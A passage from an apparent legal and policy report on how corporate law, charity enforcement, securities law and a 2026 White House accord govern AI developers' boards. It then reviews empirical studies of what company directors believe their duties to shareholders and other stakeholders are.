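Under Section 365(b), a director meets the duty to balance if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is close to the business judgment rule. A plaintiff must show that the decision failed one of these conditions, and a poor balance alone is not enough. Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to the people affected or to the beneficiaries of the public benefit. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack therefore cannot sue the directors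 for failing to balance, even if it is the sort of victim the charter is meant to protect.

A Delaware company's charter may excuse directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director's failure to balance interests as the law requires does not count as disloyalty or bad faith if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter can therefore protect that director from damages, though a court could still order the board to decide again. Owning stock does not by itself create a conflict over balancing unless it would do so in an ordinary corporation, so a director whose shares would gain millions from an early release can usually vote on it.

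Under Section 367, only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and together they must own at least 2% of the company's shares when they file. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

These thresholds are very far apart for AI developers. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at its funding round in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The 2% threshold for an unlisted company would therefore require a stake of about $17 billion, which few investors apart from Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation could reach alone. Anthropic's listing in November lowered its threshold to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83, which a small pension fund could easily afford. The listing therefore gave far more investors the right to argue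 in court that the board neglected safety, although listings are usually thought to increase the pressure for profit. Those investors can also argue that the board neglected profit, and section 365(b) makes either claim hard to win.

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on its objectives, the standards it uses and its progress, with factual evidence. The company does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that. The statute sets no special majority for giving up PBC status, so a company can do so under the ordinary rules for changing its charter.

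### Does the oversight duty reach dangers that break no law?

The balancing duty and the business judgment rule apply to decisions a board makes. The oversight duty exists for cases where a board makes no decision because it never hears about a danger.

Directors' duty of oversight began with *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million to settle charges including illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make directors liable, although he approved a settlement that required them to pay nothing. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors can be liable either for having no reporting system at all or for having one and consciously ignoring its warnings.

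For years almost every such claim failed. That changed with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker. Its products carried the bacterium listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen positive tests and critical inspection reports for years, but the board had no food-safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety, and its minutes showed no sign that the warnings had reached it. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the government's rules on inspections and manuals. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, saying that even if managers followed the rules, the board still had to make its own effort to monitor the danger most central to the business.

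In *Boeing* (2021), the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss it. After the first crash, according to the stockholders' complaint, the directors treated it mainly as a publicity problem and a legal risk. The court refused to dismiss the claim. The directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle it, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

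These cases are weak support for a general duty to watch for catastrophe, because regulators had detailed rules for both ice cream and aircraft, and judges have been much less willing to use the oversight duty where the company broke no law. In the *Citigroup* case (2009), stockholders complained that directors had ignored warnings about the mortgage market before the bank lost billions. The Court of Chancery dismissed the main claims because directors are not liable for misjudging a business risk, however large the loss.

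The closest precedent for AI may be the *SolarWinds* case (2022). Hackers had hidden malicious code in the company's software and used it to enter its customers' networks. The stockholders alleged that the full board had gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was critical to a software company, but he dismissed the claim because the stockholders had not alleged that the company broke a law and two board committees had formal responsibility for the risk. He left open whether directors could be liable for an extreme failure to monitor a purely commercial risk.

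An AI developer could therefore face a catastrophic risk that the oversight duty barely covers. The argument for extending the duty is that the court in *Marchand* relied on how central the danger was to the business and on the deaths that followed, and a model that helps someone make a weapon could kill far more people. But judges worry that without a law to measure directors against, any disaster could lead to a claim that the board should have foreseen it. Delaware's existing cases favor leaving the duty as it is.

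New statutes are making the question less important. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A board that knowingly lets executives ignore the framework is now tolerating a breach of law, which is the usual basis for an oversight claim. The statute also requires these developers to give certain safety employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. Directors who receive these reports will find it harder to claim later that they were not told of the dangers.

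### A two-month delay that costs $2 billion

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkfield, has finished a new model. Its testers find that the model can sometimes shut down a hospital's network with little human help, and they ask for two more months to fix this. The finance department expects Larkfield to lose $2 billion in sales to a rival if it waits. No statute forbids the release, and Larkfield's safety framework doesn't settle whether to delay it. The directors, none of whom has a conflict of interest, read both reports, question the people who wrote them and vote.

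If Larkfield is an ordinary corporation and the directors delay, any stockholder who owned shares at the time can try to bring a derivative suit. The stockholder must usually first ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be pointless, and must then overcome the business judgment rule. Fear of lawsuits from hospitals would be reason enough for the delay. The stockholder has a real chance only if the record shows that the directors meant to sacrifice the stockholders' interests rather than protect them over the long term.

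If the directors release the model on schedule and an attack follows, a stockholder could sue for the losses. But the directors had a reporting system and considered its reports. They made a bad decision knowing the risk, and the business judgment rule also protects that. The hospitals could sue Larkfield itself for negligence, and a large enough damages award might influence the next board more than anything in company law. The hospitals could not sue the directors for breach of fiduciary duty, because the directors owe them no such duty.

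If Larkfield is a PBC, a stockholder who objects to the delay must meet the ownership threshold and then show that no sensible person would have spent $2 billion to protect hospitals, which is almost impossible. A stockholder who objects to the release faces the same obstacles, because a sensible person might have thought the danger small or the rival's model just as bad. The main difference the PBC form makes is that the directors can record their true reasons.

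If Larkfield is a nonprofit whose purpose is the safe development of AI, it has no stockholders to complain about the $2 billion. The state's attorney general could object that the directors wasted charitable assets by delaying the model, but would have little reason to, because the delay served the charity's purpose. The attorney general would have a better case if the directors released the model to protect revenue. In California, a fellow director could also sue, and perhaps so could a donor who gave money specifically for safety. The board could still defend the release by arguing that the $2 billion would pay for years of safety research.

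| Larkfield's legal form | Who could sue the directors for delaying | Who could sue them for releasing on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | A stockholder, for the company; likely to lose unless the directors disowned stockholders' interests | A stockholder, for the company; likely to lose unless the directors ignored warnings in bad faith |
| PBC | Stockholders above the threshold; almost certain to lose | Stockholders above the threshold, or any stockholder with an oversight claim; likely to lose |
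| Nonprofit | The attorney general or a fellow director; a weak case | The attorney general, a fellow director or perhaps a donor; a stronger case if revenue was the motive |

OpenAI's operating company only partly fits the table. Its charter requires directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests on safety matters, so a suit over a delayed release would fail almost immediately. The Foundation, whose 26% stake is far above the threshold for suing, would be the most likely plaintiff over a release that came too early. But it would have little need to sue, since it can replace the directors.

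### Attorneys general, donors and *Musk v. Altman*

OpenAI is the only one of the six developers with a charity in its structure. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California used their authority over charities to win safety commitments from it without a trial. Attorneys general have no such authority over the other five. At Anthropic, for example, they could act only under more general laws, such as those against deceiving consumers.

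The most ambitious attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission in court came from a donor, Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. The federal court's January 2026 ruling, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the case. Musk sued in August 2024, alleging that he had given the money on condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it had formed a for-profit company. OpenAI has said under oath that it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed until then into that company.

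Musk's main claim was breach of a charitable trust, which is created when someone gives property that the recipient must use for a charitable purpose. He also claimed fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to make OpenAI pay its nonprofit more than $130 billion, remove Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their posts, and undo the restructuring. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the sum at $150 billion.

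OpenAI objected that a donor has no right to enforce a charity's purpose. Some lawyers agreed, including Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, who told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to become a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers disagreed. She relied on a 1964 California Supreme Court decision, which let a charity's trustees sue partly because the attorney general could not police every charity alone, and on a later case in which a donor sued a university foundation over the terms of a gift. On her reading, a charitable trust in California can be enforced by the attorney general, a trustee, the person who created the trust by giving the money, or anyone else with a special interest in it, but not by the general public. Her ruling is one trial judge's interpretation of state law, and no higher court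 has reviewed it.

It was also unclear whether Musk's gifts had created a trust at all. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that the judge called that question "a toss-up" when she refused to block the restructuring in 2025. In January she left it for trial. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the gifts had been too general to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent the money long ago. They also stressed that the nonprofit now held a stake worth about $200 billion. Because of that stake, John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified at the trial, saw no problem with the for-profit company. This argument is strong if the charity's purpose was to hold valuable assets for good causes, but weaker if it was to keep the technology open and out of investors' hands, as Musk claimed.

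Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that on May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide the merits of his claims. The only claims against OpenAI that reached the jury were for breach of charitable trust, which has a three-year limit in California, and unjust enrichment, which has a two-year limit. The cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. Musk testified that Altman's reassurances had kept him from suing earlier, and that he concluded the charity had been "stolen" only when Microsoft invested $10 billion. OpenAI pointed out that Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit company in 2018. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

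Musk promised to appeal and complained that he had lost on "a calendar technicality". He had not yet filed a notice of appeal when Mondaq's Chinese-language legal commentary *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reviewed the case some time after August 10. He had asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal at once, but she had not ruled. His antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were continuing, alongside court-ordered mediation.

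Musk is right that nobody decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. A decision would have had little to do with safety, because the case concerned promises to a donor. Law360 reported that the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence about the dangers of AI and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about them.

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually, so no single step revealed the full change. A donor in that position has to sue while the change still looks modest and the evidence is thin, or risk losing the right to sue. California's attorney general has the advantage of ten years to bring such a case. Once attorneys general have negotiated a compromise, a private plaintiff has little hope of getting more, because a judge may be reluctant to disturb it. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes Judge Gonzalez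 Rogers as "deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials".

### Penalties and securities law

SB 53 lets California's attorney general act against developers that are not charities. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if such a company fails to publish its framework, breaks it, conceals a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Larkfield would save $2 billion by releasing early, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be 0.05% of that saving. A board can also lawfully remove or weaken a safety rule in the framework, provided the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

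Illinois's law adds audits, which address a different weakness in that a developer usually knows much more than any official about whether it has followed its own rules. An auditor can't stop a release, but if directors receive a critical audit and ignore it, that looks a lot like the conscious disregard that the second branch of *Caremark* forbids.

Securities law can cost a company far more. It forbids companies and their executives to mislead investors about facts that matter to the value of the shares, which can include facts about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, to settle charges by the US securities regulator that they had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the crashes. Neither admitted wrongdoing.

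Private investors can sue too, even over an informal statement. In March 2026 a jury found that Musk had misled Twitter's investors with two posts during his purchase of the company. The judge later set aside the finding on one of them. The investors' lawyer estimates damages of up to $2.6 billion, but no court has ordered Musk to pay that amount and he has appealed, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026). A chief executive who posts that a model has passed every test takes a similar risk, although the Twitter case did not concern AI safety.

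Under federal law, every director of a company that sells shares to the public can be liable for false statements in the registration statement, unless the director made a reasonable investigation. If Anthropic's registration statement misdescribed the company's safety testing, investors who lost money could sue the directors individually.

Securities law, however, protects only investors, and only against deception. A company can release a dangerous model without breaking that law if it describes the danger honestly. Courts also tend to treat a phrase such as "safety is at the heart of what we do" as too vague to mislead anyone, whereas a promise to complete a particular test before every release is specific enough to prove false. Lawyers protecting the company therefore have a reason to prefer the vague phrase, even though it is less useful to the public.

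### The White House accord

The newest commitment that mentions boards, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has no means of enforcement. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Of the six developers compared here, only Microsoft did not sign.

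The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models' abilities and behavior during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Finally, each company will designate "an independent committee of the board of directors", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor and ensure the company fixes the problems they find.

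A committee like that would be a real change at a company whose board has never had one for AI safety. Boeing and Blue Bell lacked something similar. But the quoted terms do not give the committee power to delay or stop a release, or specify how independent its members must be. The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

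The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord as part of a light regulatory approach that the president called "self-policing". No official can fine a company for ignoring the accord, and it gives no stockholder or member of the public a right to sue. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

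The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. If a listed company tells investors that an independent committee reviews its safety audits, but no such committee meets, the statement may be misleading under securities law. If the committee does meet, its minutes will record which warnings the directors received, and stockholders who sue over a later disaster would ask for those minutes first.

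## What company directors believe the law requires: surveys, experiments and documents

At Larkfield, the fictional developer, one director may think the two-month delay is right but vote for release because she believes the law requires her to protect the $2 billion in sales. Another director may know that the law permits the delay but vote against it because he cares more about the company's growth.

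Researchers who question directors may be measuring what directors think the law says, what they think is right, or what they would do. The same director can answer each of these questions differently, and studies that seem to contradict each other have often measured different things. The studies described here concern directors in general, and none included questions about AI.

### Directors who voted against their own judgment

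*Corporate Directors and Social Responsibility*, a 2007 paper by the accounting researcher Jacob Rose, describes an experiment with 34 serving directors of Fortune 200 companies, which are among the largest in the United States. He recruited them at a national training seminar. On average they were 57 years old and had served on six boards, and 94% were men.

Each director read two cases and voted on both. In the first, a firm owns one of the last stands of old-growth forest in Oregon, and a temporary gap in federal rules lets it sell the trees for timber. In the second, a maker of plastic goods releases two toxins. The government has just limited Toxin A. University scientists have found Toxin B equally dangerous, but no agency regulates it, and the equipment to reduce it would lower profits every year for the foreseeable future.

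In both cases the firm's lawyers, accountants and outside actuaries have allowed for good and bad publicity, and the harmful choice still earns more. This wording prevents directors from relying on their usual argument that responsible behavior will be profitable in the long run.

Rose told 17 randomly chosen participants to vote as directors of a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The other 17 voted as partners in a private partnership that owned the same business.

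| Vote | As directors of a listed company | As partners |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest | 1 of 17 (6%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Reduce Toxin B | 2 of 17 (12%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

He then interviewed the participants individually. All of them had recognized the ethical problem, and most of those voting as directors found it upsetting. Almost all of these directors gave legal responsibility as the reason for their vote. "I cannot violate my responsibility to owners" merely because of personal feelings, one said. Another, a lawyer, said the early-2000s reforms that followed a series of accounting scandals had made him more careful than ever to show that he was acting for shareholders. Participants voting as partners did not mention legal liability. Opinions about a company's duties to society predicted the partners' votes but not the directors'.

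Rose reports that chance alone would produce gaps this large less than 0.1% of the time. That is right for the toxin case, but his published counts for the forest case give about 1.5% by the test he used, so the evidence there is weaker than he claims.

The gap is better established than its cause. Partners differ from directors in their legal duties, but also in that they are partly giving up their own money. A director might refuse on moral grounds to spend strangers' savings on a forest, whatever she thinks the law says, and the remark about "responsibility to owners" fits that view as well as it fits a belief about the law. American partners, the comparison group, also owe legal duties to one another. And the directors explained themselves after voting, when they could use the law as a respectable excuse.

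Some partners may also have answered to look good. Rose asked everyone how most other people in the same role would vote, because people often reveal their own leanings when they describe others. Fourteen of the 17 partners said they would reduce Toxin B, but only eight expected most partners to do so. Two directors said they would reduce it, and one expected most directors to. If the answers about others are more honest, the role still has a large effect, but the split is closer to 6% of directors and 47% of partners than to 12% and 82%.

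Only one participant voted against profit in both cases while in the director's role. He served as a social responsibility officer on two real boards and believed that this position gave him extra legal protection. He defended his votes by saying that the financial estimates were probably wrong. Rose suggests that boards might behave more responsibly if they gave more directors such a role, but this idea is based on one man, who may have taken the job because he already held these views.

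Rose assumed that directors must maximize shareholders' wealth, so he concluded that ethics courses would do little and that the law would have to change. But American courts apply a looser rule. His participants may have been following a stricter rule than any judge would have imposed. If so, better legal advice could change some votes without any new law.

### Turning court cases into a score

Rose put similar people in two roles and compared their votes. Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2011), in *Shareholders and Stakeholders*, instead studied how directors differ from one another. They wanted to measure shareholderism, a director's general tendency to side with shareholders when shareholders' interests conflict with those of other stakeholders, such as employees, customers or neighbors.

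Adams and colleagues wrote to all the resident directors, chief executives and deputy chief executives of the 288 companies listed in Sweden in 2005. Of 1,372 board members, 502 replied (36.6%), as did 126 of 424 chief executives and deputies (29.7%). These rates are high for such busy people. The sample could still be skewed because almost two-thirds of the board members did not answer, although the researchers write that surveying a whole population avoids this problem.

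The questionnaire contained five vignettes, which are short invented cases. Four drew on real lawsuits, with the names and industries changed:

- *Dodge v. Ford* became a choice between lowering prices for customers and paying out profits to shareholders.
- *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, the case about the ballpark without lights, became a dispute over a recreation center's opening hours.
- *Parke v. Daily News*, a British case from 1962, concerned a newspaper publisher that wanted to give its workers more than the law required when it closed.
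- *Credit Lyonnais v. Pathé*, a Delaware case from 1991 about the film studio MGM, supplied a conflict between shareholders and creditors.

The fifth vignette asked which of two statements of corporate philosophy a company should put on its website.

Lawsuits make good material because the directors in them faced a real conflict, and someone objected strongly enough to the outcome to sue. Judges had also ruled for shareholders in some cases and for the board in others, so respondents could not easily guess a correct answer.

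The recreation center case shows how the scoring works. Its full wording appears in an earlier version of the study, *Shareholders and Stakeholders* (Adams, Licht and Sagiv, 2010). Corporation C runs a large center in a city and closes it at 7 pm to preserve the character of the surrounding neighborhoods. Longer hours are normal in the industry and would be profitable, and a shareholder demands them. Respondents imagine that they are directors of C and mark how far they agree that the company should open "for as many days and hours as is financially profitable", and how far they agree that it should keep its current hours.

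The researchers score each answer from 6 for "strongly agree" to 1 for "strongly disagree". They subtract the score for the proposition that favors the neighbors from 7, so that a high number always means a leaning toward shareholders. For example, a director who moderately agrees with longer hours scores 5 on that proposition. If she also slightly disagrees with keeping the current hours, that answer's score of 3 becomes 4, and her average for this vignette is 4.5.

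A director's shareholderism is the average of eight such numbers, two from each of four vignettes. Adams and colleagues left out the creditor vignette because answers to it did not correlate with answers to the others. The remaining answers were fairly consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.77, where 1 would be perfect), so a director who favored shareholders over workers was likely to favor them over customers and neighbors too. This suggests that directors bring a general outlook to these conflicts.

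The average score was 4.19, moderately above the scale's midpoint of 3.5. When the failing media company closed, regular directors and chief executives rated the proposal to pay everything left over to shareholders above 5 on average. Even directors appointed by employees favored longer hours for the recreation center, although the Illinois court had allowed the Cubs' board to put the neighborhood first.

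The website question produced the opposite result. Regular directors and chief executives had just sided with shareholders in three concrete disputes, but they preferred a public statement that promised to balance competitive returns with fair treatment of employees, customers, suppliers and communities. They rated it at about 3.9, compared with about 3.0 for a statement that the company had a single overriding purpose, to create value for shareholders.

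### What predicted the score

Adams and colleagues also gave respondents a standard psychological test of personal values. Directors scored higher on shareholderism if they attached more importance to power, achievement and independent thought. They scored lower if they cared more about universalism, meaning the welfare of all people and of nature. These four values accounted for 21% of the variation in scores.

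Who had appointed the director accounted for another 16 percentage points. In Sweden, unions can appoint two or three directors to the boards of most companies with more than 25 employees. These directors owe the company the same legal duties as the others, but they scored much lower on shareholderism. The unions may have chosen people who already leaned less towards shareholders, or the job may have changed their views. Either way, the difference matters for any company where an outside body selects some of the directors.

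Gender, age, experience and the number of other board seats added only four points. Owning shares made no measurable difference, but for most directors the researchers knew only whether they were listed as shareholders, not how much they owned.

Adams and Licht later used a revised questionnaire abroad. *Shareholderism Around the World* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports answers from 1,100 directors who grew up in 55 countries and served at companies in 23. Personal values again predicted directors' scores, as did culture. Directors from countries that emphasize equality or harmony leaned less toward shareholders. Directors who had grown up outside their company's home country favored other stakeholders more than local directors did.

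The sample is less global than the number of countries suggests. *Shareholders and Stakeholders around the World* (Licht and Adams, 2019), an earlier version of the study, lists 1,109 directors, of whom 462 served at American companies. The United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom supplied about 80% of the sample, and Austria supplied two directors.

The average score in that version was 3.50, almost exactly the midpoint. The researchers had replaced the creditor vignette with one about a heavily indebted takeover and now counted all five vignettes in the score, so the result doesn't show that directors elsewhere care less about shareholders than Swedes do.

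Comparing the two studies does show which findings hold up:

| Characteristic of the director | Shareholderism in Sweden | Shareholderism in the international sample, 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| Values power, achievement and independent thought | Higher | Higher |
| Values the welfare of all people and of nature | Lower | Lower |
| Is a woman | Lower | Higher, on weak evidence |
| Is older | Lower | Higher |
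| Was appointed by employees | Much lower | Not tested |
| Grew up in another country | Not tested | Lower |

The results are consistent for values but reverse for gender and age. The international data do not support appointing more women, as the European Commission has proposed, to make a board more attentive to the public. Appointing foreigners would not change a board much either, since they differed from local directors by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on a six-point scale. In most versions of the analysis, values, background and country together explained only about 15% of the variation among directors, so most of it remains unexplained.

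### Does the law make no difference?

Adams and Licht found that a country's legal tradition, whether English common law or continental codes, did not predict its directors' scores. They infer in the CLS Blue Sky Blog article that rewriting directors' duties may have little effect. In *Varieties of Shareholderism* (2020), Licht goes further and suggests that legal instructions about a company's purpose "might be an exercise in futility". He notes that directors' scores form a rough bell curve, with very few at either extreme, even though the law in places such as Delaware seems to require a clear choice.

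This is compatible with Rose's finding, although his directors said that the law had decided their votes. Everyone who took the international survey answered as a director, and most probably believed that they owed shareholders something. A belief that nearly all respondents share cannot explain the differences between them, even if it strongly affects them all. Rose could detect its effect because half of his participants did not answer as directors.

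Legal tradition is also a poor measure of what the law requires of directors. The United States, India and Saudi Arabia all count as common-law countries in the data. Licht and Adams tried more specific measures and reported that directors leaned less toward shareholders where creditors had stronger legal protection. But the result was statistically reliable in only one of the two analyses that included creditor protection. With 23 countries, such tests can easily miss a real effect or find a false one. Licht describes a better approach, in which he and Adams asked legal experts how far each country's company law puts shareholders first.

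Even that approach would leave out what directors themselves believe the law requires. A director in Delaware may never have read a judgment and is more likely to have learned the rule from the company's lawyers, a training course or the other directors. Their versions may differ, so researchers have to ask her what she believes.

### Asking directors about their duties

Jones, Marshall and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed several hundred directors of listed and unlisted Australian companies for *Company Directors' Views Regarding Stakeholders* (2007). Australian law requires directors to act in the best interests of the company, and the survey asked them what they thought this meant.

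| What acting in the company's best interests requires | Share of directors |
|---|---|
| Balancing the interests of all stakeholders | 55% |
| Acting in the interests of all stakeholders to secure shareholders' long-term interests | 38.2% |
| Considering only shareholders' long-term interests | 6.6% |
| Securing shareholders' short-term interests | 0.3% |

Asked more generally, 94.3% said that the law was broad enough to let them consider people other than shareholders. A director can consider workers or neighbors and still put shareholders first, so these answers don't necessarily contradict the view that Rose heard from his directors in the same year. The directors split almost evenly on the more detailed question, where 45% thought that shareholders' interests were the ultimate aim, though most of these directors would pursue it by treating others well.

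The Melbourne survey also offers rare evidence on whether directors with different beliefs about the law have different priorities. Among directors who thought the law required balancing, 33.8% ranked shareholders first, compared with 55.5% of those who thought their duty was ultimately to shareholders. The second group was also less willing to cut the dividend (the regular payment to shareholders) if the company got into difficulty. However, Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how they ranked employees or in their readiness to cut jobs and pay.

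This belief about the law was therefore associated with greater protection for shareholders, but not with harsher treatment of workers. The survey doesn't show whether directors favor shareholders because of how they understand the law, or interpret the law to suit opinions they already hold.

Among the Australian directors, 58.7% said that their priority in a downturn would be to reduce or suspend the dividend, and only 14.9% chose cutting staff. If the company did better, 60.8% would first raise the dividend and only 24% would first raise pay or bonuses. Shareholders ordinarily take more of the losses in bad years and more of the gains in good ones, and cutting a dividend keeps money in a company that they own. So the downturn answer is weak evidence about whether directors would make shareholders permanently poorer to protect someone else.

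Directors agree even more when the question is broader. In a 2019 survey by Stanford University and Diligent, a company that sells software to boards, 89% of nearly 200 directors called the interests of other stakeholders important. Almost any director could say so, including one who would keep releasing Toxin B. Adams and colleagues cite a similar result from a 1989 study by Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver, in which most of the surveyed directors of large American companies felt more accountable to stakeholders than to shareholders.

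### What companies sign and what their boards approve

Researchers can check what directors tell them against company documents, most of which were written for reasons unrelated to the research. The best-known test concerns the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies. In August 2019, 181 of them signed a statement declaring "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders". The statement replaced the association's earlier position that companies exist mainly to serve shareholders.

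In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), Lucian Bebchuk, a law professor at Harvard, and Roberto Tallarita reasoned that a real change in a company's purpose would be important enough to need the board's approval. They therefore asked the signatories' companies who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, 47 said the board had not approved it, and one said it had.

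These figures are self-reported, and only about a quarter of the companies answered. Few of the others probably had board approval, because a company whose board had formally endorsed the statement would have had good reason to say so. The lack of a vote is harder to interpret. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the chief executives did not expect the statement to change how they ran their companies. A chief executive could agree but say this was because the company already treated its stakeholders well and had nothing to change.

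To test that explanation, Bebchuk and Tallarita read companies' corporate governance guidelines, in which a board sets out its role and procedures. Most still described the directors' task mainly as serving shareholders. In a later study, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), they looked at more than a hundred listed companies that had joined the statement. Many had revised their guidelines since signing, but generally without improving the position of other stakeholders. When shareholders proposed steps to carry out the statement, most companies that responded said in official filings that signing it required no such changes.

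That last finding is the strongest, because a company risks legal trouble if it misleads investors in a filing. It shows that the companies did not regard the statement as a commitment to act differently, though their directors may still have cared about employees or the public.

Guidelines are also weaker evidence of directors' beliefs than they appear. Lawyers usually draft them, often by adapting another company's text, and choose wording that will be safe if a shareholder sues. A board may approve them in a few minutes. The guidelines then reflect what the lawyers consider prudent, although directors who hear the same advice for years may come to believe it.

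Companies also describe their duties differently to different readers. Adams and colleagues cite a study of the websites of 100 Fortune 500 companies, in which 64 companies promised to look after all stakeholders, 22 put shareholders first within legal and ethical limits, and only 10 mentioned shareholders alone. The public reads websites, while investors and courts read governance guidelines. In Germany in the 1990s, by contrast, many companies wrote in their annual reports that they were devoted to shareholder value, although German law and their own practice still favored a wider group. A researcher who relied on one kind of document could have reached the wrong conclusion in either country.

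### Why the methods disagree

The evidence looks less contradictory once each result stands next to what the researchers measured.

| Study | What it measured | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | What directors would do, and the reasons they gave afterwards | 15 of 17 would keep releasing the toxin | Small sample; partners differ from directors in more than legal duty |
| Adams and colleagues | What directors think a company should do in a conflict | Average of 4.19 out of 6, on the shareholders' side | No stakes; no question about the law |
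| Jones and colleagues | What directors think the law says, and their priorities | 55% say they must balance all interests | General questions with little conflict |
| Stanford and Diligent | What directors call important | 89% include other stakeholders | Agreeing costs nothing |
| Bebchuk and Tallarita | What companies formally approved and wrote | 47 of 48 had no board approval | Reveals little about individual beliefs |

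Directors' answers differ most according to whether the question forces a choice between shareholders and other stakeholders. Most directors side with shareholders when they have to choose, even though they express support for all stakeholders when they don't. The Swedish survey is the best evidence for this because the same people gave both kinds of answer within a few minutes, so differences between countries, decades or samples cannot explain the gap.

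Respondents also want to make a good impression, which can skew their answers in different directions. In a survey about social responsibility, most people will want to appear kind. At a training seminar for directors, where the instructors talk about duty and liability, they may prefer to appear disciplined. The directors in Rose's experiment may have exaggerated their loyalty to shareholders, and the partners may have exaggerated their concern about the toxin.

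A low response rate is harder to correct for, because nobody knows how the directors who did not reply would have answered. Some may ignore the questionnaire because talk of stakeholders irritates them, and others because they worry that a frank answer could embarrass their company.

Even an honest respondent may be wrong about what she would do. A participant who votes for the forest in an experiment cannot be sued or lose a board seat over it, and no chief executive is in the room arguing for the timber sale. Rose also told his participants as a settled fact that the harmful choice was more profitable, and he acknowledges that real trade-offs are rarely so clear. When the estimates are uncertain, a director who wants to protect the public can argue that doing so will eventually be profitable, as the social responsibility officer did, while one who wants the revenue can just as easily argue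 that the danger is exaggerated. Both can believe they are obeying the law, so beliefs about the law may matter less in a real boardroom than they did in the experiment.

Researchers could check whether directors' answers predict their later votes if they could match the two. But as Adams and colleagues note, board minutes rarely record how individuals voted, and companies keep most minutes private.

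A more practical step would be to repeat Rose's experiment with a third group voting as directors of a PBC. Like the listed company's directors, they would be spending other people's money, but they would also have to weigh the public's interests. If most of them reduced Toxin B, that would suggest that the legal form changes decisions. If they voted like ordinary directors, either they had not understood what the form allows or the law was never the main reason for their votes.

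## What AI companies' directors and filings say about their duties

The surveys and experiments on directors' beliefs did not cover AI companies. For those companies, most of the public evidence comes from statements that directors and executives made for purposes such as defending a lawsuit, selling shares, keeping a charity's tax exemption or celebrating a stock-market listing. Each purpose gave them a reason to describe their duties in a particular way, but some risked far more than others if they said something false.

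### What a false statement would cost

| Kind of statement | What the speaker risks by lying | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Prosecution for perjury, with up to five years in prison | Bret Taylor on OpenAI's nonprofit |
| Securities filing | Lawsuits by investors, action by the regulator and, for deliberate lies, prosecution | Anthropic's registration statement |
| Charity's tax filing | Prosecution of the officer who signs it | OpenAI's mission statement |
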